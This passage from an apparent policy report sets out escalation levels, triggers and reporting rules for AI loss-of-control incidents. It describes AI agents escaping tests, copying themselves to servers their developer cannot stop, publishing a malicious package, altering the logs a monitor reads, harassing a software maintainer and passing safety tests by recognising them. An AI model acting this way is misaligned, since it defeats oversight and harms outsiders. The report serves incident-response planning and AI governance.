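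**An agent that reaches an outsider's system** is at Level 3, like the one that got into the Medicare portal. The Institute for Security and Technology also reviewed a Level 3 case at Anthropic, in which the model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on the open internet during a test. The package was available for about an hour and ran on fifteen computers whose owners had nothing to do with the test, but the agent itself was still where Anthropic and its testing partner could stop it. If the package had installed a working copy of the agent, the case would be Level 4.

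The UK case shows why the wording of Level 3 includes staff. The institute's testers had allowed internet access, and the agent never got its code accepted. A ladder that covered only computers would put this at Level 1, as a blocked attempt. But it was blocked by one maintainer's good judgement, and the agent was already trying to influence an outsider who had not agreed to take part in any test.

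**Copies that run where the developer cannot stop them** are at Level 4, including the forty idle ones. One phone call can solve the problem, but nobody has control until somebody makes that call and the cloud company answers. If the company deletes the copies and can show that there are no others, the incident may spend less than an hour at Level 4.

**The same across several countries** is Level 5 only if stopping the copies takes more than one government. An officer should count the authorities whose help is needed, not the countries where copies are running. If a single cloud company can delete copies in both Dublin and Singapore, the case stays at Level 4. If the servers belong to unrelated firms in five countries and some of those firms do not answer, it is Level 5. Level 5 also includes loss of control in the strict sense, but it begins earlier, so nobody has to prove that the situation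 is desperate before declaring it.

Some incidents will straddle two levels. On 16 July, Hugging Face knew that an agent had been on its servers but did not know whose it was. The right declaration would have been "Level 3, confirmed; Level 4, suspected", because nobody could say whether the agent had a developer able to stop it.

The levels do not measure harm, so an agent in a hospital's network and an agent in a hobbyist's website are both at Level 3. It seems better to accept this than to complicate the levels, because the hospital will need its own emergency plan and the national cyber response anyway, and those already deal with harm. The officer should report the harm alongside the level so that nobody mistakes a low level for a mild incident.

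### How a ladder goes wrong

The most common failure is a pair of levels that nobody can tell apart. The cyber schema has this problem with "demonstrable" and "significant", and the AI warning scale has it with "several" and "widespread". Even INES has it between Levels 0 and 1, a boundary that the IAEA finds subjective at times and advises people not to spend time on. Designers can check for the problem with little effort by giving the same ten written cases to several duty officers separately and comparing their answers. If the officers keep disagreeing about one boundary, the designers should reword it or merge the two levels. The illustrative ladder would probably have trouble between Levels 3 and 4, since a developer may wrongly believe it can stop an agent.

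A top level that officials are afraid to declare is harder to fix. Gruetzemacher's Class 2 is the clearest example. Putting an incident in that class means judging that it warrants shutting down critical infrastructure, and he expects that the shutdown itself would almost certainly be catastrophic. He wants very confident verification first but admits that it may not come quickly. Any official would look for reasons to call the incident Class 1 instead. Level 5 of the institute's scale has a related fault, because it applies only once corrective measures have failed and harm has reached national scale, when a declaration adds little. A top level is more usable if its trigger is a fact that someone can check, and if declaring it convenes the people who could order drastic measures without committing them to any.

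The third failure comes from using one scale for both publicity and response. The IAEA warns that when organisations use INES ratings to measure performance, they come under pressure to justify lower ratings. An AI developer would face similar pressure if declaring a "Level 4" incident could lower its share price, just when responders most need an honest rating. The United States keeps its two nuclear scales separate. The NRC's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale* explains that plants do not have to use INES to classify events or to notify anyone outside the site. The NRC sends the IAEA a rating for events at Level 2 or above and for those that attract international public interest.

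The public still needs some measure of how serious an AI incident was. In August the Institute for Security and Technology complained that analysis of the summer's events was either very alarmist or too dismissive. An independent body could publish a rating once the facts are established, on a scale that looks nothing like the response ladder. The institute's own scale uses the same six colours as the US cyber schema, so an official who hears that an AI incident is "orange" could reasonably think of either scale.

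## Setting the triggers that move an incident up or down

A usable trigger is a condition that somebody has the data to check, that can be checked in time to act, and that two officers would read the same way. A duty officer can act on "an agent has opened a connection to a machine outside the test network" much more easily than on "the system poses a serious risk to the public". The officer may have no data on the risk to the public, may not learn the answer until next month, and may disagree about it with the officer on the next shift.

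Triggers are often hard to apply for lack of data. Under California's SB 53, the theft of a model's weights (its parameters) counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The developer may see the theft but is unlikely to see what the thieves do afterwards, and the people who see the harm may never hear of the theft. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of gap "detection asymmetry" and adds that developers, who see most hazards before anyone else, have the least incentive to report them.

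Most public sources are fast enough for research but too slow to trigger a response to an agent that can take over a company's servers in half a day. According to the study's longer companion paper, the OECD's automated monitor of AI news processes events one to four days after it first registers them, and most entries reach the AI Incident Database, a public archive, weeks or months late.

There is less evidence on whether officers would agree. The companion paper reports that language models and people disagreed on 20% of severity ratings in one large repository of AI risks. Two trained officers might agree more often, but they would have less time.

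### A test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues built a framework for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, then walked ten cases through it. An assessor asks eight questions in order:

1. Was AI a causal factor? If not, the assessor discards the case.
2. Is the system in scope? Some laws exclude military systems, for example.
3. Has a condition for immediate escalation occurred? There are three: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a leak of a dangerous model's weights without confirmed containment; and a developer that lacks confirmed ability to intervene in, correct or shut down a system. None of them requires proof of harm.
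4. Does the incident share a root cause with recent ones? If so, the assessor judges them together. The time window is about 30 days for a shared technical component, 60 for similar uses or users, and 90 for the same behaviour in different models.
5. Has harm occurred in a recognised category, and has it reached Level 4 or 5 on a five-level severity scale?
6. Does stopping the spread require international coordination?
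7. Does irreversible harm in one country have consequences for others?
8. Did people narrowly avoid severe harm from a failure that could affect other systems too?

The outcome is *escalate* (countries need to coordinate), *alert* (they should share information or offer help) or *discard* (no international response, though a national one may still be right).

| Incident | Outcome | What decided it |
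|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers use Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | Severity |
| Users of xAI's Grok make sexualised images of real people without consent | Escalate | Grouping, then harm in at least 12 jurisdictions |
| Researchers find an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
| Chatbot users suffer psychological harm | Escalate | Grouping, then severity and spread |
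| A coding agent publicly attacks a software maintainer | Alert | Hazard that could grow |
| Indian police disrupt an alleged ricin plot | Discard | No confirmed AI involvement |
| The Israeli military reportedly uses AI to select targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI allegedly does not warn police about a user who later attacks a school | Discard | AI did not cause the harm |
| Russian military intelligence runs an influence campaign with generative AI | Escalate | Grouping, then severity |
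| A linked network plants disinformation in AI training data | Escalate | Grouping, then severity |

The assessors rated the attack on the software maintainer, the test's loss-of-control case, as an alert. In February 2026 an agent using the name MJ Rathbun offered code to matplotlib, a charting library, and a maintainer rejected it. The agent then researched the maintainer and published a blog post accusing them of bias and "gatekeeping". The assessors judged that the agent had stayed within its execution environment and that its developer could still intervene, so they did not escalate immediately. The harm affected one person, and they scored its severity at 2 to 3. They decided on an alert at the last question, because the same behaviour across many agents could do severe harm.

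An alert seems a fair result for one hostile blog post, but the reasoning behind it is weak. The third question is whether the developer lacks *confirmed* ability to shut the system down. Nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model behind it, so it is hard to see who could have confirmed that ability. Read literally, the question calls for immediate escalation. The case would be "Level 3, confirmed; Level 4, suspected" on the illustrative ladder, because the agent had targeted an outsider and nobody knew whether a developer could stop it.

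Other results raise similar doubts. In the shorter paper, the espionage case triggers immediate escalation, but in the companion paper it meets none of the three conditions for immediate escalation and escalates on severity instead. The companion paper gives the psychological-harm case an aggregate severity of 4 in one place, and in another rates it below Level 4 in every category. The framework proposes no excluded domains, yet the military case, probably the most severe of the ten, dropped out because of an exclusion. The final outcomes are the same in both papers, which is reassuring. But if one team can describe the same case in two ways without time pressure, two tired officers on a night shift will probably do so too.

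Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that ten incidents cannot represent every risk and that other assessors might make different judgements. They also chose the sample and applied their own framework to it. For anyone designing triggers, the larger gap is that nearly all ten were events someone had already found worth recording, so the test can show which serious incidents a framework misses but not how often it would raise false alarms.

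### How rules miss incidents

Of the four patterns of under-detection found in the comparison with existing law, the most damaging for loss of control is **waiting for confirmed harm**. All four kinds of serious incident in the EU's AI Act involve harm, with a partial exception for violations of fundamental rights. Gomez and colleagues argue that triggers should apply before harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its effects. An escaped agent could easily meet all of these conditions.

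**Judging incidents one at a time** can hide harm that builds up across them. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, though no single image would have crossed a severity threshold. The summer's test breaches raised the same problem because each developer at first saw only its own breaches.

Legal drafting can produce thresholds that nobody can test. One category in the AI Act covers breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so an officer would first have to work out which obligations apply and what counts as a breach. SB 53's definition of catastrophe uses precise figures, more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage, but leaves out many serious events. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* recommends agreeing on measurable proxies before an incident. For loss of control, a proxy could be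 as simple as "an instance is still running ten minutes after the stop command".

The last pattern is **treating a continuous condition as a single event**. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. This condition has no start or end, so a trigger based on its existence is either always on or never on. Gomez and colleagues propose the approach banks use for fraud, which is to tolerate a normal level and escalate when losses exceed it. The same approach would suit blocked attempts by AI agents. A developer that blocks a thousand a week should log them all and escalate when the number doubles or a new kind appears. This approach requires a reliable baseline, and each developer currently sets its own.

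### Triggers in health, nuclear power and finance

The International Health Regulations, the treaty under which countries report outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO), use a list of diseases and a set of questions to determine what countries must report. A country must notify the WHO of even a single case of smallpox, polio from wild virus, SARS, or human influenza from a new subtype. For other events, officials ask whether the public health impact is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify the WHO, even if officials have not confirmed the cause.

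Both the list and the questions would be useful for AI. The list suits conditions so dangerous that discussion only wastes time, such as a copy of a frontier model on a machine its developer does not control. The questions catch conditions that nobody thought to list. Lists also go out of date. For example, the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)* describes a change to the decision procedure to help countries better detect and report outbreaks of unknown coronaviruses.

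Nuclear operators leave less to judgement. Their triggers are *emergency action levels*, which the Arizona Emergency Information Network's *Emergency Action Level* defines as the specific events or symptoms that indicate to station staff that an emergency is under way. A radiation monitor reading above a preset value would be an example. Once the plant reaches one of these levels, written procedures specify the response. The operator does not have to judge whether the situation is an emergency, because engineers decided that when they chose the value. AI developers can copy the method for network connections, credentials and stop commands, but they know much less about which readings come before a disaster. A threshold set for one AI model may also be wrong for its successor, whereas reactor designs stay the same for decades.

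Under EU financial rules, incidents that are individually minor can together count as one major incident. Article 8 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) allows this only if they have happened at least twice within six months and have the same apparent root cause. An EU cyber security rule, reproduced in Springlex's *Recurring incidents* (2024), applies the same two conditions and also requires the incidents together to meet a criterion for financial loss. Because the shared cause need only be apparent, a firm can group incidents before an investigation has proved the cause.

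Six months is also far longer than the 30 to 90 days that Gomez and colleagues propose, but their own test suggests that those windows are too short. The incidents in the Russian influence campaign formed a chain, which broke whenever the next incident came after the window had closed. An agent's first probe and its later escape could easily be four months apart, so six months seems the better starting point for AI.

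### The arithmetic of false alarms

No trigger is right every time, so a designer has to decide how many false alarms to accept. Let *p* be the probability that control has really been lost, *C* the cost of acting, and *L* the loss that acting would avert. Acting costs *C* whether or not the alarm is real, and on average it saves *p* times *L*. It is worth acting when the saving is larger than the cost:

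*p* > *C* / *L*

Suppose suspending an agent for a day costs $50,000 in lost work and would avert a $1 million loss if the agent had escaped. Then *C* / *L* is 5%, and the developer should suspend the agent whenever the probability of escape exceeds 5%.

A single alarm may not meet that threshold, even though it sounds low. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 agent tasks a month, of which 10 involve a real escape. Its monitor catches 99% of real escapes and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless tasks. In a month it flags about 10 real escapes and about 1,000 harmless tasks, so only about 1% of its alarms are real. Escapes are so rare that even an accurate monitor produces far more false alarms than real ones.

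At a 1% chance of an escape, suspending the agent is not worth the money, but having an engineer look at the logs is. If a look costs $500 and catching an escape saves the same $1 million, a look is worth the money whenever the chance of an escape is above 0.05%. All the checks together cost about $500,000 a month and find escapes that would have cost about $10 million.

Now suppose the engineer's check is as accurate as the monitor and its mistakes are independent of the monitor's. The check wrongly confirms about 10 of the roughly 1,000 false alarms and correctly confirms nearly all of the 10 real escapes. About half of the confirmed alarms are therefore real, which is well above 5%, so the developer should suspend the agent.

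This is why thresholds should be low for the cheap early levels and high for the costly later ones. Acting at the early levels provides the information needed to decide whether to move to the later ones. If closing a data centre cost $6 million and would avert a $10 million loss, the threshold would be 60%, and even two alarms would not be enough to reach it.

The formula also leaves out how false alarms affect the people who review them. The developer's engineers would see more than 30 alarms a day and find that 99 in 100 were false. After a month, they would probably start to close alarms without reading them. A designer can reduce the problem by automating the first check, rotating staff, and staging a few escapes to see who notices.

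The formula becomes unreliable when the possible loss is extreme. If the loss would be $1 trillion, the $6 million closure would be worthwhile at a probability of 6 in a million. Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe that precisely, so a frightened official could use the formula to justify almost anything. The formula also assumes that the measure works. For the most drastic steps, it seems safer to require a few observable facts that officials agreed on beforehand and to use the arithmetic only as a check on them.

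### When the evidence is ambiguous

Suppose that an agent has behaved suspiciously and its developer runs a safety test, which the agent passes. How reassuring this is depends on how likely a dangerous agent would be to fail. If officials think there is a 10% chance that the agent is dangerous, and a dangerous one would pass only 5% of the time, a pass brings the chance down to about 0.6%. But if the agent could recognise the test and behave well for its duration, it might pass 90% of the time. A pass would then lower the chance only from 10% to about 9%. (Both figures assume that a harmless agent passes 99% of the time.)

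Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say AI systems have already shown they can strategically adjust their behaviour under evaluation. Uuk and colleagues were less convinced by the evidence up to mid-2025 that models know their own situation. A trigger should work whichever of them is right, so a failed test can move an incident up, but a passed test should not be enough to move it down. Records of what the agent did outside the test are better evidence, particularly if they are stored on machines the agent could not reach.

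Monitors will also contradict each other. In the example above, an all-clear from the engineer exactly cancels the monitor's alarm and returns the probability to 1 in 10,000. This holds only if the two make independent mistakes. If the engineer reads the same logs as the monitor, and the agent has altered them, the engineer's check adds very little evidence. When readings conflict, a plan can let the more worrying one set the level by default until someone explains the disagreement. The explanation should include why the alarming monitor was wrong, because a normal reading from the other monitor doesn't account for the alarm.

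The pressure to wait for proof is harder to handle, because the people who apply it often have good reasons. Lawyers want to avoid a false statement, and managers want to keep a valuable run going. The ricin case in the stress test shows how easily this pressure can override a framework. Under the framework's first question, assessors should provisionally keep a case when confidence about AI's role is low, but they discarded the plot because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. The companion paper asks whether the framework needs a "hold for investigation" status. It probably does, with a named investigator and a deadline for their report, because without these a held case would in effect be discarded.

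### Declaring on suspicion or on confirmation

If officers wait for confirmation before declaring an incident, they will rarely embarrass themselves and people will take each declaration seriously, but they will declare late, often very late. At OpenAI, the June alert came 23 days before the company connected its agents with the Hugging Face attack. Requiring confirmation also lets whoever controls the investigation control when officers can declare.

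Declaring an incident on suspicion gains time but leads to more mistakes. The companion paper warns that escalating with low confidence can cause needless disruption and reduce trust in the process. It also gives a reason to accept some of that risk. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that keeping one's options open has value when an action has uncertain consequences and may do irreversible damage. Gomez and colleagues infer that the first classification should reflect the worst case that fits the evidence, and that assessors can revise it later.

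This goes a little too far. For an unknown agent on an unknown server, the worst case that fits the evidence is nearly always terrible, so every early report would start near the top of the scale. Some responses also close off options. Wiping a server, for instance, may destroy the only record of where an agent went. Arrow and Fisher's argument supports taking reversible actions early, but it is equally a reason for caution about irreversible ones.

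A sensible compromise is to declare an incident on suspicion and match the measures to the level of confidence. A *suspected* incident is enough to justify telling people, saving the logs and suspending the agent. Expensive measures require a *probable* incident, and irreversible ones require a *confirmed* incident unless the plan names an exception. Each declaration should also have a review time, but it stays in force after that time until an officer changes it, so that an incident cannot end because everyone was too busy to review it.

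The triggers below are illustrative ones for the five-level ladder. The times are guesses that a developer would need to test.

| Level | Trigger | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Blocked | A safeguard refuses an action outside the agent's task | The developer |
| 2. Inside | An agent uses a credential, machine or message channel that its task does not list | The developer |
| 3. Outside | An agent signs in to, changes or disrupts an outsider's system without permission, or tries to deceive or pressure an outsider | The developer or the outsider |
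| 4. Beyond the developer | An instance still runs ten minutes after the stop command; or a copy appears on a machine the developer cannot switch off; or nobody can identify the developer within an hour | The developer, a cloud company or the outsider |
| 5. Beyond one country | Stopping the system needs an order that the declaring government has no power to give, and nobody abroad has stopped it within two hours of a request | The national authority |

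Every level also needs one trigger based on the officer's own judgement, to cover cases the table leaves out. Under the Level 2 trigger, the agents' messages alone would have required OpenAI to declare in June.

### Standing down

An incident can look finished well before it is, as OpenAI's did on 23 July. The companion paper separates recovery into stages, which helps explain this kind of mistake. *Containment* means the system has stopped doing harm, which people can usually judge within hours. *Control restoration* means the developer can again direct, modify or shut down the system, which may take days or weeks to establish. A system can stop doing harm while its developer still cannot control it. Repairing the technical damage may take months, and social effects such as lost trust may take years.

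Waiting for all of this would keep an emergency open indefinitely. An incident can leave the upper levels once somebody has checked that it is contained and under control.

| What to verify | Who should verify it | If nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| Every known copy has stopped | The companies that own the machines, from their own records | Keep the level and widen the search |
| The developer can stop the system on command | An outside evaluator who watches a trial stop | Keep the system switched off |
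| Passwords and keys the agent could have read no longer work | The owner of each account | Treat the account as compromised |
| The route the agent used is closed | Security staff who do not run the affected service | Do not restart the activity |

The declaring officer decides when to lower the level, but the evidence should come from people who gain nothing from an early finish, so the team that wants its servers back should not be the one to certify that they are clean. The officer should move down one level at a time and tell everyone who received the original warning. Requiring somewhat stronger evidence to leave a level than to enter it helps keep the incident from moving back and forth between two levels several times in a night.

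Officials often won't be able to show that no copies remain, because a stolen copy on a disconnected drive gives no signal. They can still estimate how much a search has reduced the chance that one survives. Suppose they think that chance is 20%, and a search that would find a surviving copy 80% of the time finds nothing. The chance falls to just under 5%. If another day of restrictions would cost $50,000 and would avert a $1 million loss if a copy survived, the restrictions are worth keeping only when the chance is above 5%, so officials could lift them by a narrow margin. If the copy is good at hiding, the search is less reliable and the remaining chance is higher.

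An officer who can no longer identify a running copy can lower the confidence rating from "Level 4, confirmed" to "Level 4, suspected". Expensive measures then end, while cloud companies keep looking for known traces of the system and one named office keeps the file. Gomez and colleagues borrow a comparable idea from environmental clean-up, where regulators may accept some remaining contamination if it is safe for the land's next use. They add that what one country finds acceptable may still harm its neighbours, so a government should not make this decision alone if copies may be abroad.

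Counting copies of an open-weight model is pointless because anyone may have one. The test should be whether the instances that caused the incident have stopped, and whether the owners of similar systems have closed the same route.

People stop noticing a suspicion that stays open indefinitely. The plan should set a date, perhaps six months out, on which the officer either gives a fresh reason to continue or closes the case. After the case is closed, one credible sighting should reopen it at its old level, without a new argument about whether the evidence is good enough. The stress-tested framework has no such mechanism, so an old incident stays outside the framework's window even when new evidence links it to a current one.

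## Getting the warning out of the company

A warning passes through several people between the engineer who sees the problem and the first official who hears of it, and any of them can delay it. The table shows the path a warning takes through a typical developer.

| Decision | Who holds it | How it stalls |
|---|---|---|
| Is this odd enough to report? | The engineer or on-call responder | The activity looks like what the test was meant to produce |
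| Has the incident reached a level on the ladder? | The duty safety lead | The lead fixes the technical fault and declares nothing, or nobody has the job that night |
| Should the run stop? | An executive, or whoever the company has named | The run is expensive and the executive is asleep |
| Does any law require a report? | The company's lawyers | They wait for facts that only an investigation can supply |
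| What should the message say? | The chief executive and the press office | Each reviewer asks for another draft |
| What should I do about this message? | The duty official at the receiving agency | It arrives through a web form that nobody reads until morning |

If each decision takes only three hours, the message leaves the company after 15 hours, which is longer than the agents needed to take over several of Hugging Face's clusters. A plan can save most of that time by not making the message wait for the lawyers and the press office. The duty lead's declaration triggers a short first notice, and the others work on the fuller report that follows. The engineer also needs a second number to call if the duty lead does not answer.

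### What developers have put in writing

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 developers' published policies for managing catastrophic risks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best policy scored 34% overall and the median was 18%.

One criterion was whether a company had defined escalation procedures for incidents. NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%, partly because it committed to regular safety drills. Anthropic, xAI and the Emirati company G42 scored 50%, and OpenAI scored 25%. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and Cohere all scored 10% or less.

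OpenAI lost marks because its procedure described how to escalate a report but not what anyone would do about the danger, such as pausing a run or cutting off access. If a risk of severe harm developed quickly, the company could ask its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, to handle the report on a "fast track". The group's chair should then coordinate with the company's leaders for "immediate reaction as needed". The fast track also starts only after somebody has decided to write a report, so it would have done little to help the on-call staff in June, who saw no need to stop the test.

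An earlier version of OpenAI's framework included safety drills, which the company dropped in favour of continuously testing its safeguards. That testing is valuable and can show whether a safeguard holds, but a drill is needed to show whether anyone responds when one fails.

A plan also needs a named person who can stop a run. Among the three leading developers, Anthropic came closest to this in its 2025 framework. Its Responsible Scaling Officer approved relevant training and deployment decisions, and the company committed to developing procedures for pausing training and restricting access in an incident. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee made the final decision on deployment, and the board could reverse it. Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind no credit for an executive risk officer, and found only a reference to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" that review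 changes to the framework. These arrangements suit planned decisions better than emergencies, because an executive who approves training runs is little help overnight unless a deputy on shift has the same power.

The scores measure what companies publish, so a company with a good private procedure would get no credit for it. They also describe 2025 frameworks, and some developers have since changed their procedures. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI said it was specifying who may pause or terminate an activity. Anyone assessing a current framework should check whether it names a job title, provides cover on every shift, and explicitly permits stopping a run without asking first.

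An article in Tech Policy Press (2024) had already criticized the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI for lacking detailed plans for incidents after a model's release. It recommended a playbook that sets out staff roles and lines of communication for each trigger.

### How a nuclear plant does it

US nuclear plants avoid most of these delays by giving one person the authority to declare an emergency. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's emergency planning rules, every shift has an emergency director, who can take advice but cannot delegate the decision. Once the instruments show that the plant has passed an emergency action level, the operator has 15 minutes to declare an emergency and then another 15 minutes to notify state and local government.

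The rules also warn operators not to treat the first 15 minutes as a grace period for fixing the fault to avoid a declaration. OpenAI's responders did something similar with the compromised software service in July, though no rule prohibited it.

An AI developer could create a similar job fairly easily. The director should come from outside the team that wants the run to continue, and should be able to suspend an agent and notify the authorities without approval. Covering all 168 hours of the week would take at least five people, a modest cost for a company that trains frontier models.

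The time limits are harder to copy. A nuclear plant operator compares a reading with a preset value, while an AI duty lead may have to work out what an agent was doing from thousands of lines of logs. One hour to declare an incident and another to notify officials seems a reasonable starting point, and drills could shorten both limits. Local officials near a nuclear plant also have their own emergency plan and know what an "alert" requires of them. A ministry that hears "Level 3" from an AI developer will know what to do only if it has adopted the same escalation levels.

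### What the law requires

California's duty to report comes from the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), which is in force. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect on the same day, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois penalties in the table come from a summary by Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments.

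The European Union's AI Act sets a general duty to report, and the code of practice adds deadlines for developers who sign it.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty | Internal models and tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or from access to a model's weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | Covers internal models; excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it |
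| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as California, if the model has a link to New York |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as California |
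| EU AI Act | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights obligations | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market |
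| EU code of practice | The Act's triggers, plus serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying out its own weights | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm | Same as the Act | None of its own; signing is a way to show compliance with the Act | Arguable: it refers to a model's whole life cycle |

The three state laws clearly cover models that a company uses only internally. They define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, whether or not the public can use it, and their reporting systems must record whether an incident involved internal use. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries could help an official understand a later incident, but they are too infrequent to serve as warnings.

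SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" twice. The definition in the whistleblower chapter, which Gomez and colleagues cite, counts the theft of model weights when it leads to death, injury or property damage. The definition in the chapter that requires developers to report incidents counts theft only when it leads to death or injury, so the reporting duty is narrower than the cited definition suggests.

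All three states also require developers to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. But the rule applies only to a "critical safety incident". It might not cover an agent that was about to endanger hospital patients but had not yet hurt anyone or deceived its developer.

The developer has the duty to report an incident, but others may learn of it first. A victim such as Hugging Face can report as a member of the public, but the state offices can choose whether to review such a report, whereas they must review one from a developer. An escalation plan should treat both kinds of report alike, since the outsider will sometimes have the better evidence.

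### One incident under five sets of rules

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 February 2027, an engineer at a large developer finds that an agent escaped from a hacking test over the weekend. The agent copied the unreleased model it runs on to rented servers, where the developer cannot stop it. It also altered the logs that the developer's monitor reads. Nobody has been harmed. This is a confirmed Level 4 incident on the illustrative ladder.

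| Law | Due by Wednesday evening | Due by day 15, Tuesday 16 February |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Nothing | A report, if the altered logs meet the test for deception |
| New York RAISE Act | Nothing | A report by 9 a.m. on Thursday, on the same condition |
| Illinois SB 315 | Nothing | A report to each of the two offices by 9 a.m. on Thursday, on the same condition |
| EU AI Act | Nothing | Nothing, unless harm follows |
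| EU code of practice | Nothing | An initial report by Saturday, if the code covers an unreleased model |

No official would have been entitled to a report by Wednesday. The company would have to file the state reports only if the altered logs showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", and its lawyers could reasonably say that one quiet copy does not meet that standard. If they also concluded that the European code did not apply, the company would not have to tell anyone in government by day 15 either.

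The New York and Illinois deadlines run from Monday morning only if the engineer's findings were enough by then for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. If the company took a week to find the altered logs, the 72 hours would start a week later. California's clock starts when the developer discovers the critical safety incident itself, which leaves even more room to argue about the date. A better rule would start the clock at the first observation that meets a trigger, such as a copy that does not respond to a stop command.

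A timely report might still be of little use. The state laws require it to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, but not whether the system is still running or who can stop it. The official on duty would need those two facts first, along with the level, the confidence rating and a phone number. New York does require large developers to keep the names of three contacts on file, so the official would at least have someone to call.

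### Why companies stay quiet

A report is a dated admission that the company lost control of an AI system, and a victim's lawyers may later ask for it. The news could also lower the share price or disrupt a funding round. Executives may also be embarrassed, particularly if they have told customers that their safeguards work.

California's maximum fine of $1 million is small for the developers it covers. It applies only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it is less than 0.2% of revenue for even the smallest of them. Amendments to the bill reduced the maximum from $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. Smaller frontier developers must also report but do not face this penalty.

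The three states protect companies that report incidents from embarrassment more than from liability. All three exempt incident reports from public-records requests and require their annual public summaries to be anonymous. But in Illinois the Attorney General receives every report and, according to Carahsoft, is the only official who can enforce the penalties. A company that wants help with an incident therefore has to report it to the office that could take it to court.

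California's law may also encourage vague plans, because a large developer can face a fine for breaking its own published framework. A company that promises to notify the state within an hour risks a fine that it could avoid by promising to notify "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues add that it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation. Legislators could remove this incentive by setting minimum requirements for every framework, including a duty officer and a time limit. New York goes a little further than California by requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they handle incidents.

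The laws give lawyers less reason to fear mistakes in an early report. The states prohibit materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. All three laws also let a developer amend its report as it learns more.

### Protecting the people who speak up

An employee can sometimes get a warning out when the company will not. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who discloses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's AI rules. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to an action against them, such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

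The protection leaves out some of the people who might notice a problem first. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer who maintains a software service and notices strange traffic may not qualify, and amendments to the bill removed contractors. Other employees can still report violations under California's general whistleblower law, but the events of June might not have been a violation. SB 53's list of protected recipients includes the Attorney General and federal authorities but omits the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

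Large developers in California must also offer an anonymous internal channel. Anyone who uses it gets a monthly update, and the company's officers and directors see the disclosures at least once a quarter. That schedule is far too slow for an escaped agent, but the disclosures could reveal that managers keep ignoring alerts. Illinois's law also protects whistleblowers, but New York's final version omits such protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

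Anthropic's 2025 framework let staff report violations anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer and take complaints about that officer to the board. Anthropic scored 90% for this, while OpenAI scored 25% because its framework guaranteed neither anonymity nor freedom from retaliation.

Whistleblower laws help people who are willing to accuse their employer. Most early warnings are less dramatic, and the person who has to give them may have made the mistake. Aviation deals with this through no-blame reporting. International aviation rules require no-blame investigation of near misses, as Gomez and colleagues note. In the United States, pilots can report their own errors confidentially to a NASA-run system. If they report within ten days, the aviation regulator will generally waive the penalty for an unintentional violation.

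The obvious objection is that this shields negligence. A developer could ignore three alerts, file a report after the fourth, and then claim protection for all four. Victims would reasonably feel that the company had avoided responsibility just by filing a report.

The American pilots' scheme partly addresses this problem by excluding deliberate violations, crimes and accidents. The regulator can also find that a pilot broke a rule even when it waives the penalty. An AI scheme could protect the report while letting investigators use the company's logs, which would show when staff first saw the problem. Anyone who concealed or falsified evidence would lose the protection.

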